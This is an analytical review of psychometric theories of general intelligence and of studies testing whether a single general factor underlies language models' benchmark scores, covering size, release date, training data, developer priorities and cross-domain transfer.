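Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's account does not eliminate g. In this view, an element that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided g into parts and renamed them. The argument has some merit, because a person's total stock of elements does behave like g. But two people can have the same total and be strong in different elements, which is not possible if g is one quantity.

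*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three other objections that critics have raised to Thomson's theory, all of them empirical. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few elements. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although the tasks look alike. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the others, whereas damage to a shared pool of elements should impair abilities generally. Thomson also never specified what the elements were, which makes the theory hard to test.

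**Mutualism.** Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one mental process and aᵢ is its growth rate. Kᵢ is the limit the process would reach by itself (not the number of tests, as above), and Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i. Growth stops when each process reaches its own limit plus the help it gets from the others, xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

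The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. The limits varied at random, so a person with a high limit for one process was no more likely to have a high limit for another. The processes did not correlate without mutual help, but when every M was just 0.05, they correlated at about 0.5 and a single general factor fitted the data well.

Solving the equation shows that small effects between processes are enough because they add up. Raising one person's limit for one process by 1 point eventually raises that process by 1.14 points and each of the other 15 by 0.19, so the others together gain more than twice as much as the process itself. The resulting correlation between processes is 0.51, and by the formula above the first component accounts for 54% of the variance. One simulated person may score well because of strong memory processes and another because of strong language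 processes, with no common quantity causing both scores.

On this account, tests in the first three years of life hardly predict adult intelligence because the processes have not yet had time to influence each other. Van der Maas and colleagues produced clusters of verbal or spatial tests by making the help stronger within groups of processes than between them. The simulations show only that mutualism could produce g, because the researchers chose the strength of the help and did not estimate it from real children.

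Kovacs and Conway revived the idea of sampling in their process overlap theory, but said more about what the tests sample. In their theory, a test question requires both processes specific to its subject, such as spatial ones, and executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many tests use the executive processes, though no single process is necessary for all of them.

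A strength in one domain cannot make up for a weakness in another, because the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of getting through each part. Someone with a 50% chance on the executive part of a puzzle and a 90% chance on the spatial part has a 45% chance of solving it, and perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 50%. Executive processes are a bottleneck that hides differences in other skills, so the theory implies that tests should correlate more strongly in groups with weaker executive functioning.

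Kovacs and Conway cite experiments in which people watched two streams of letters and digits and had to switch between them on a signal. Some participants did not follow this instruction, even though they could repeat it correctly afterwards. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test did this, but very few of those who scored above average did. Kovacs and Conway also argue that if people used one general ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation, brain damage should not be able to impair just one of them. Defenders of g can reply that the damage affects a narrower ability lower in the hierarchy.

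On this view g is a result of the scores and not their cause, much as socioeconomic status is an index of income, education and occupation. Kovacs and Conway (2019) accordingly interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities. Conway and colleagues admit that the theory treated the executive system as a "black box", without specifying which processes matter or how they are related. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to the original paper, suggests as a compromise that the positive manifold may have many separate causes in the brain and still reflect a single trait at the level of psychology.

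### What follows for a composite score

Correlations alone cannot show which of these explanations is right, and the same is true for AI benchmarks. If benchmark scores correlate strongly and one component dominates, models might have a single general capability, or the benchmarks might draw on overlapping sets of many separate skills.

For prediction, it often doesn't matter which explanation is right. If ten tests each use a random 40 of Thomson's 100 elements, they correlate with one another at 0.4. Their total then correlates at 0.59 with an eleventh test of the same kind, while any one of them correlates with it at only 0.4. The total would also correlate at 0.59 if a single general ability produced the same correlations between the tests. In either case, the composite predicts better than a single test because it averages out what is peculiar to each one.

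The explanations predict different results when something raises one of the scores. If the improvement is in a single ability behind all the tests, the other scores should rise in proportion to their loadings. If it is in a few of Thomson's elements, only scores on tests that use those elements will rise. Under mutualism, the gain would spread to other abilities, but weakly and after a delay. Finding out which of these happens requires evidence on what else improves when a score goes up, for example after practice or coaching, because correlations between people's existing scores do not show it.

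The figure of 0.59 assumes that the eleventh test draws on the same pool of elements as the first ten. A new kind of task that depends mostly on elements outside the pool would correlate much less with the total, and no one could predict this from the ten tests' correlations with each other.

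## Evidence for a general factor among language models

Researchers can treat models as test-takers and run the factor analyses that psychologists run on people, to check whether benchmarks correlate and whether one dimension captures most of the differences between models. Most studies since 2023 have found that nearly all benchmarks correlate positively and that one factor accounts for between two thirds and nine tenths of the variance, compared with 40–60% in people. The share depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included, and a single factor rarely fits the data completely.

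### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. The models had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network), and the tasks included summarising news articles and solving mathematics problems. The average correlation between scores on pairs of tasks was 0.56.

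Three factors scored best on a criterion that balances fit against simplicity. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next word of a text. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), probably because such training replaces the goal of predicting text with the goal of giving useful answers.

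These results conflict less with a general factor than they seem to. If 27 tests correlate at 0.56 on average, the first principal component accounts for at least 58% of the variance, which is near the top of the human range. The three factors also depend on very few models. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored more than three standard deviations above the mean on reasoning, while no other model scored much more than one above it. Those two account for 78% of the variation in the published reasoning scores, and one small model accounts for more than half of the variation in language modelling. The fit was also poor, at 0.61 on the Tucker–Lewis index, where 0.95 is the usual threshold for a good fit. A second statistical method gave similar factors, but it used the same 29 models.

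*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analyzed all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. The models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters. Ilić dropped every subtest on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, about the level of guessing. Of the 22 that remained, 19 were subjects from a single benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU. One factor accounted for 85% of the variance in scores, and the figure was the same for 88 models on ten language tests from another leaderboard, GLUE.

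Ilić then repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten subtests at random, and the general factors from the two sets correlated at 0.99 on average. This resembles what Johnson and colleagues found in people, but it is much weaker evidence. Most of Ilić's subtests came from one benchmark, and they correlated with one another at 0.84 on average, so total scores on any two sets of ten would correlate at about 0.98 anyway. The main exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions and had a loading of 0.57 on the general factor, compared with an average of 0.92.

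In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from the leaderboard, many of them slightly altered copies of others, and removed the near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on their 12 tests, nine of them built from MMLU questions, all correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average.

Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor above four narrower abilities, as in modern theories of human intelligence, but that model did not produce a usable solution. A model with only a single factor fitted poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.81. The model that fitted had a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. They chose it after seeing the data, so it still needs testing on a fresh sample. The general factor in this model accounted for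 66% of the variance. This is lower than Ilić's 85% partly because the methods differ, since a plain first component would account for at least 75% of the variance in the same 12 tests.

### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac considered why the factor was stronger in language models than in people. Their tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, and longer tests give more reliable scores. None of the tests was spatial, so the set was narrower than a good IQ battery. Narrowness cannot fully explain the difference, because even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

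They called the factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. They treat intelligence as the capacity to complete new tasks, and achievement as what someone has already learned to do. A language model's training text may have included many problems similar to those on the tests, so its scores could reflect achievement. They cite the psychologist Douglas Detterman's proposal that a computer should take a unique set of IQ tests written by experts, without anyone adding data or algorithms to help it.

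Factor analysis cannot show whether composite scores measure a general capability. Marks in school subjects also have a strong general factor, so we would expect one among models that differ in how much they have learned. It would help to test whether models keep their ranks on problems unlike anything in their training data.

### Newer samples

The models in those early studies were far weaker than current ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It applied parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in randomly shuffled data. Only one factor met this criterion. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

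They also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on one of the tests, which involves finding the missing picture in a visual pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that standard benchmarks, most of which use text, miss some visual ability. People averaged 81% on the picture puzzles and about 44% on a text version, while models generally did better on the text version.

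A general factor also appears in tests of creativity. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. After the researchers statistically removed differences in fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, one factor still explained 76.8% of the remaining variance. This may be because creative tasks have something in common besides reasoning, or because the measure of reasoning was too imprecise to remove all of its influence.

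Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions in six benchmarks from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures and preferred the one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The alternatives included a single general factor alone and a set of six unrelated abilities. They concluded that the general factor is real and stable, but that a single factor is "untenable" as an account of the data.

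The single factor still predicted answers fairly well. Hardy and colleagues held some answers back from the fit and compared right ones with wrong ones in pairs. The single factor gave the right answer the higher probability 90% of the time, and adding the benchmark factors raised this to 95%.

With the general factor accounted for, models set up for chat-style instructions did much better on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and tended to do worse on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, though the MuSR estimate was less stable. Developers' choices can therefore raise one score and lower another even when there is a strong general factor.

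### Removing the time trend

Benchmark scores could correlate only because later models tend to beat earlier ones at nearly everything. Krakauer tested how much of the general factor remains without this trend.

The data covered 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance and the second for 7%.

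Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The trend accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, with the other benchmarks in between. The distances still correlated positively for all ten pairs of benchmarks. The correlations averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, to 0.90, between GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component now accounted for 77% of the variance.

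This is good evidence that benchmarks correlate for reasons other than the passage of time, because models that scored above the trend for their date on one benchmark usually did so on the others. The 77% figure may still be too high, because Krakauer's curves show scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond levelling off as they near the maximum. If scores on several benchmarks bend away from a straight line at the same dates, their distances from the line will correlate for that reason alone. Removing the trend also does not remove differences in size between models of the same date, and Kearns suspects that the common factor mostly reflects size.

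### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer also argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has since weakened as developers specialised. The argument rests partly on separate analyses of four periods, using all the main benchmarks except GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
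| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension emerged then, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall broadly. But the period has four models, which is too few for parallel analysis, so Krakauer calls the second dimension only "suggestive".

Four models provide almost no evidence for a second factor. Krakauer reports an eigenvalue of 1.88 for the second component, and a common rule of thumb keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1. A component's eigenvalue is its variance, and with four tests the eigenvalues must add up to 4. Four models can differ from their average in at most three independent directions, so at most three components can have any variance. The three largest eigenvalues therefore average 1.33, and it is unremarkable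 for the second to be above 1.

The value of 1.88 also appears to be a mistake. A first component with 64% of the variance has an eigenvalue of 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for all the others. For the two middle periods, the paper gives second eigenvalues of 0.28 and 0.49 in one place and 0.24 and 0.42 in another. The higher values are too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. Dividing 1.88 by this factor gives 1.41, which is close to the average of 1.33.

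The fall to 64% is no more informative, because if only four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. The benchmarks in this period had an average correlation of 0.43, but with four models, the 95% confidence interval for a single pair of tests with that correlation runs from about −0.9 to 0.98.

The earlier decline has more data behind it. With GPQA Diamond included, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, each with seven models. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between models, arguing that release dates barely matter within six months. But the first of these periods lasted 13 months, when scores on MATH were rising by 34 points a year, and included GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. A wider spread of ability would raise the correlations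 in that period even if its models were no less specialised.

Chance could also explain the decline. The two percentages correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With only seven models in each period, a difference that size for one pair of benchmarks is smaller than its standard error. Averaging over ten pairs reduces the error only somewhat, because all ten correlations come from the same models.

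Krakauer's other evidence comes from subtracting the first component and correlating what is left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. But arithmetic forces a result like this. The five benchmarks had almost equal loadings, so subtracting the component is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. The five remainders then add up to zero, and a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the remainders have equal variance v and an average covariance c, the variance of their sum is

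5v + 20c = 0

so the average correlation, c/v, is −1/4. In general it is −1/(K − 1) for K tests. Five benchmarks that measured one ability plus random noise would also give −0.25.

The individual correlations are more informative because some are far from −0.25. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. Krakauer describes the first pair as reasoning and the second as execution, but they could equally be hard and easy benchmarks. On the ECI's S-curves, as a single capability increases, scores rise first on easy benchmarks and then, once those level off, on hard ones. With a method that assumes straight lines, this can look like a second ability. In any case, the pattern concerns only the 10% of the variance outside the first component.

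The general factor may have weakened, but these data cannot establish that. The much larger sample of Haznitrama and colleagues shows no sign of a second factor, though its 75% figure could also be partly due to mixing weak and strong models.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | One factor, 85% |
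| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66%, plus a weaker one |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | One factor, 81.5% |

**Range.** Correlations are higher in a sample that runs from tiny models to the best available. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at r across all models, and someone then selects models whose scores on the first benchmark have only a fraction u of the original spread. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the new correlation is

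ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If two tests correlate at 0.9 across a group of models, halving the spread of scores lowers the correlation to 0.72, and cutting the spread to a quarter lowers it to 0.46. When ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first principal component explains 91% of the variance; at 0.46, it explains 51%. A figure like Ilić's 85% therefore reflects differences across a very wide range of models, and is little evidence of a general factor among the best few.

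Burnell and colleagues' sample combined models with and without instruction training, which raised some scores and lowered others. Such a mixture produces extra factors, which might have been weaker or absent if all the models had received the same training.

Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating them all as independent makes results look more certain than they are. A correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.77 with 591 independent models, but 0.50 to 0.86 with 30. These versions do not necessarily make the general factor look stronger, though. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results whether they kept 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models.

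Shared base models may still hide some structure in the scores. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* covers more than 1,500 leaderboard models and controls for the base model as a common cause of their scores. It finds three linked capabilities, with general problem-solving influencing instruction following, which in turn influences mathematical reasoning. Correlational data can support this causal order only under strong assumptions, but the result suggests that one dimension may describe differences between families of models better than differences within them.

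The choice of tests affects how strong a general factor appears, because scores on 19 subjects from one exam-style benchmark will correlate more strongly than scores on 27 varied tasks. In Krakauer's data, HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro to the five main benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 62%. But the number of models with complete scores also fell, from 19 to nine, and this may have contributed to the drop as much as the added benchmark did.

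Tests that are too hard or too easy can understate correlations. If nearly all models are guessing, or nearly all are close to full marks, much of the remaining variation is chance and cannot correlate with anything. If half of a saturated benchmark's variance is chance, a true correlation of 0.8 with a perfectly reliable test would be measured as 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57. Ilić had good reason to drop tests near the guessing level, but the 85% therefore applies only to tasks that most of the models could do to some extent. Saturation may also explain some of the apparent weakening in Krakauer's data, since average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods.

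### How often one number gets the order wrong

A single score is useful if it usually ranks models in the same order as individual benchmarks do. Suppose a general factor accounts for 77% of the variance on a benchmark, as in Krakauer's analysis without the time trend. The benchmark's loading on the factor is then √0.77, or about 0.88. If scores follow a bell curve, the benchmark and the factor will rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 16% of the time (arccos(0.88)/π). The chance is about 20% if the factor accounts for 66% of the variance, and about 10% if it accounts for 90%.

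Reversals are much more common between models with similar factor scores. If the factor explains 77% of the variance in benchmark scores, two models one standard deviation apart on the factor swap places on the benchmark about 10% of the time. Two models a fifth of a standard deviation apart swap 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models' leaderboard ranks with their ranks on a general factor, which they estimated while accounting for model size, training and contributor. The two rankings correlated at 0.86. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

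## What could produce a general factor in models

A single factor accounts for most of the variation in models' scores on many sets of benchmarks, but it need not be a capability. Anything else that varies between models and affects all their scores, such as size or the developer's budget, could produce the same pattern. There are five main candidates, and several could contribute at once.

| Possible source | What to expect if it is the main one |
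|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Training that improves one skill improves the others, even on kinds of task the developer never trained for |
| Model size and training compute | Benchmarks hardly correlate among models of the same size and training cost |
| Release date | Benchmarks hardly correlate among models released at about the same time |
| Shared training data | Models that learned from the same material have similar strengths, and scores on tasks unlike that material do not follow the general factor |
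| Developers paying to improve every skill | Training in one domain does little for the others, and a developer with unusual priorities makes a model with an unusual profile |

### Release date and size

A model's release date stands in for things that improve over time, such as training methods and computing power. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. However, time cannot be the whole explanation, because Krakauer's correlations stayed positive after the time trend was removed.

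Kearns examined model size using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of code draws. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task to predict scores from the number of parameters. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task.

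If size alone caused the correlations, they should fall to about zero once its effect is removed. After Kearns subtracted the predicted scores, the average correlation was still 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, so the first component's share of the variance across the 19 tasks fell from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains part of the general factor in this sample, but most of it remains.

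### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is mainly a proxy for size. In a standard factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Size explained 47% of the variance in models' scores on this factor, even though the factor analysis used only benchmark results.

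Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

task score = loadings × capabilities + task-specific error

The remainder lets two models of the same size differ in capability. The error term absorbs quirks of individual tasks, such as confusing wording. Kearns also replaced the straight lines of the standard analysis with S-curves that start at the guessing rate.

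This version had no dominant factor. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns interprets the largest as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning steps and intuitions about meaning, and the third, found mostly in the biggest models, as keeping track of many steps. Kearns therefore calls the dominant factor "illusory".

That conclusion is too strong, because Kearns changed two things at once. A version with the S-curves but without the size term split the variance in almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%), so the S-curves, rather than the size term, broke up the dominant factor. Size also explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the new factors, which on average is close to the 47% it explained in the factor they replaced. The model allows its factors to correlate, so a general ability could still sit above them, as g sits above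 verbal and spatial abilities in people. Including size did improve the model's scores on two standard criteria that balance fit against complexity, which is a reason to include it but does not show that the general factor is only size.

Kearns's prediction test is more informative. Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. The lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task were then used to fit the relationship between capabilities and scores, and that relationship was used to predict the top 20%.

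| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components of the other tasks | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |

The gap between the last two methods could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task. But both methods predicted better than model size did on all 19 tasks. This supports premise 3, since the scores carry information that model size doesn't. The support is limited because all 19 tasks use the same multiple-choice format, so some of what carried over may have been skill with that format.

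### Why size may not be a rival explanation

If model size can cause general capability, a correlation between size and the general factor is not evidence against that capability. For example, cars with bigger engines tend to accelerate faster, tow heavier loads and climb hills better. A factor analysis of performance on these tasks would find a general factor that correlates strongly with engine size. Power is still a real property of the cars, and bigger engines produce more of it, so subtracting the effect of engine size would remove real differences in power.

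Kearns treats model size as a cause of capabilities, but says that the thesis's data cannot establish causation. Larger models may do better on most tasks because they have more of some general ability, or because size improves many separate skills at once. Controlling for size cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Scale also includes both model size and the amount of training data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mathematical skill was strongly associated with the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning and scores on BIG-Bench Hard were more closely linked to model size. Instruction following was more weakly associated with both. Two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text, so part of the correlation of 0.48 that remained in Kearns's data may come from training data. Benchmark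 scores would probably show at least two dimensions if developers increased size and data independently, but increasing them together makes the scores look more like a single dimension.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a single underlying ability might be the ability to compress text. A language model can compress text by encoding likely words in fewer bits. A word to which the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth takes three. Across 31 models and 12 benchmarks, bits per character correlated with average benchmark scores at about −0.95, so models that compressed text better tended to score higher. The models came from different organisations and varied in size, design and training data.

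This is good evidence that skill at predicting text was closely tied to benchmark performance at the time. However, the researchers matched the texts to the skills, using computer code for coding and research papers for mathematics, so the result within each area could hold without an ability common to all areas. They also tested models before the later stages of training, which have since become much more important.

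### Shared training data

Models from different developers learn from much of the same internet text, and some also learn through distillation, in which a student model imitates a stronger teacher model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a form of distillation in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's feedback. Students generally got better at mathematics even when all the questions were about code or science. They could also gain mathematical skill from prompts that only tested whether they followed instructions. The subject of the questions mattered less than whether the teacher and student had the same origin.

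A student model can therefore pick up many of its teacher's strengths together. If some students learn more from the teacher than others, they will be better at many things, and their benchmark scores will correlate even if the teacher's skills are quite separate. This could account for some of the general factor among the many models that learned from others, though the experiments don't show how much. It explains less about the strongest models, which have no better model to imitate.

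### The component that separates Claude from other models

The fifth candidate is a developer's budget and priorities. Greg Burnham examined it in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), using principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI. The analysis covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Burnham estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

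The first component accounted for about half the variance. This is a smaller share than in most of the earlier studies, but Burnham's benchmarks were more varied and included tests of video understanding and computer use. The benchmarks that contributed most to the component all had positive weights of similar size, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

A second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. These benchmarks had the largest weights on it:

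| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using desktop software | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using desktop software | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall in a picture | −0.28 |
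| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A high score on this component means that a model is better at long practical tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than is typical for its general level. A colleague of Burnham's recognised that the pattern described Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

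The method of filling gaps may exaggerate the pattern, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, and the estimates could make the family look more alike than it is. But Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), a later analysis that compares separate indices, found a similar pattern. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general ECI on that index.

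### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham describes two worlds that could produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of those abilities.

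AI systems have looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, could do nothing else. Early large language models looked more general, since training them to predict ordinary web text was enough for them to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark tables would look much the same whether the scores depended on a single general ability or on the developer's total budget. Suppose there are ten skills, and the budget accounts for 70% of the variance in each, while the other 30% is specific to that skill. Any two skills then correlate at 0.7, and the first component accounts for 73% of the variance. Replacing the budget with a single ability changes none of these numbers. As with Thomson's dice, the correlations show that the scores have something in common but don't identify what it is.

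Burnham treats the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and practical tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That rules out the purest form of the deep world, in which a developer could not choose what a model is good at. It is much weaker evidence about how separate skills are, because a strong general ability can coexist with modest specialisation, as it does in people.

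Developers' spending is another clue. They spend much of it on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the industry that supplies these tasks. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack could cost about $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such training environments. The first tasks covered coding and mathematics, and suppliers now see rapid growth in tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

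In a contingent world, developers would buy training tasks for one kind of work after another. But they might also do this if skills carried over well, since direct practice could still be the cheapest way to improve at valuable work. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them carries over less well to other skills. If that is right, some kinds of training transfer more than others, which fits neither extreme.

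### Burnham's proposed test

Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, and checking whether its scores correlate with the general factor. They should correlate in a deep world but not in a contingent one, where no developer would have invested in that skill.

Outsiders do not know what developers trained their models on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them. If so, a collection of well-known new benchmarks would include too many that the usual leaders do badly on, making the general factor look weaker than it is.

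The ECI now includes some unusual benchmarks, such as chess puzzles and mystery games, but including them does not settle whether the index measures a general capability. A proper test would compare models' scores on an unusual benchmark with their scores on a version of the index that excludes it, using models of similar size and date.

Factor analysis finds only abilities in which models differ, so it misses any ability that every model has or every model lacks. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a method for rating tasks on 18 separate demands, raises this as a general objection. Learning from experience may be one such ability. In one of the new tests, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and there was little evidence that they learned from it. If no model can learn this way, the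 ability cannot appear in a factor analysis. A general factor therefore describes how models differ from one another, but not how broad their abilities are.

### Whether training in one domain improves others

Experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in another come closer to distinguishing between the two possibilities, because they show whether changing one skill affects others, but their results are mixed.

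In some experiments, training a model on one kind of task substantially improves its performance on another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks, such as working with spreadsheets and scheduling. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of work on real software projects, rose by 5.8 percentage points. The share of attempts in which the model ran formal tests of its code also nearly doubled. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep track of goals and check its work, which helps in both domains. However, their experiment did not isolate which feature of the tasks caused the improvement, and they work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks and so has an interest in the result.

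*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands, and its score on that task rose from 32.8 to 47.0. The model also improved at predicting the results of actions in software projects (52.0 to 63.5), web searches (20.2 to 32.0) and other tools (53.5 to 58.5), though it wasn't trained on these. The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments behave. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and the model had never been trained on this kind of prediction before, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what the task required.

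Training on mathematics has had more varied results. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reported gains of up to 14.5% on tests of science, coding and knowledge after training only on mathematics problems. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found only limited gains outside mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 models that were strong in mathematics and found that the gains carried over to other domains in some models but not in others.

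In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding without raising its scores everywhere else.

In this theory, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Suppose a model tries algebra on 50% of problems, a systematic search on 30% and an argument from symmetry on 20%, and training rewards only algebra and search. In the idealised case, symmetry disappears and the other two keep their proportions, at 62.5% and 37.5%. If the model applies these habits to new kinds of problems, its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5% on those that only a search can solve, and falls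 from 20% to zero on those that require symmetry. The result depends on both the model's earlier habits and the training, which could be why Qwen and Gemma diverged.

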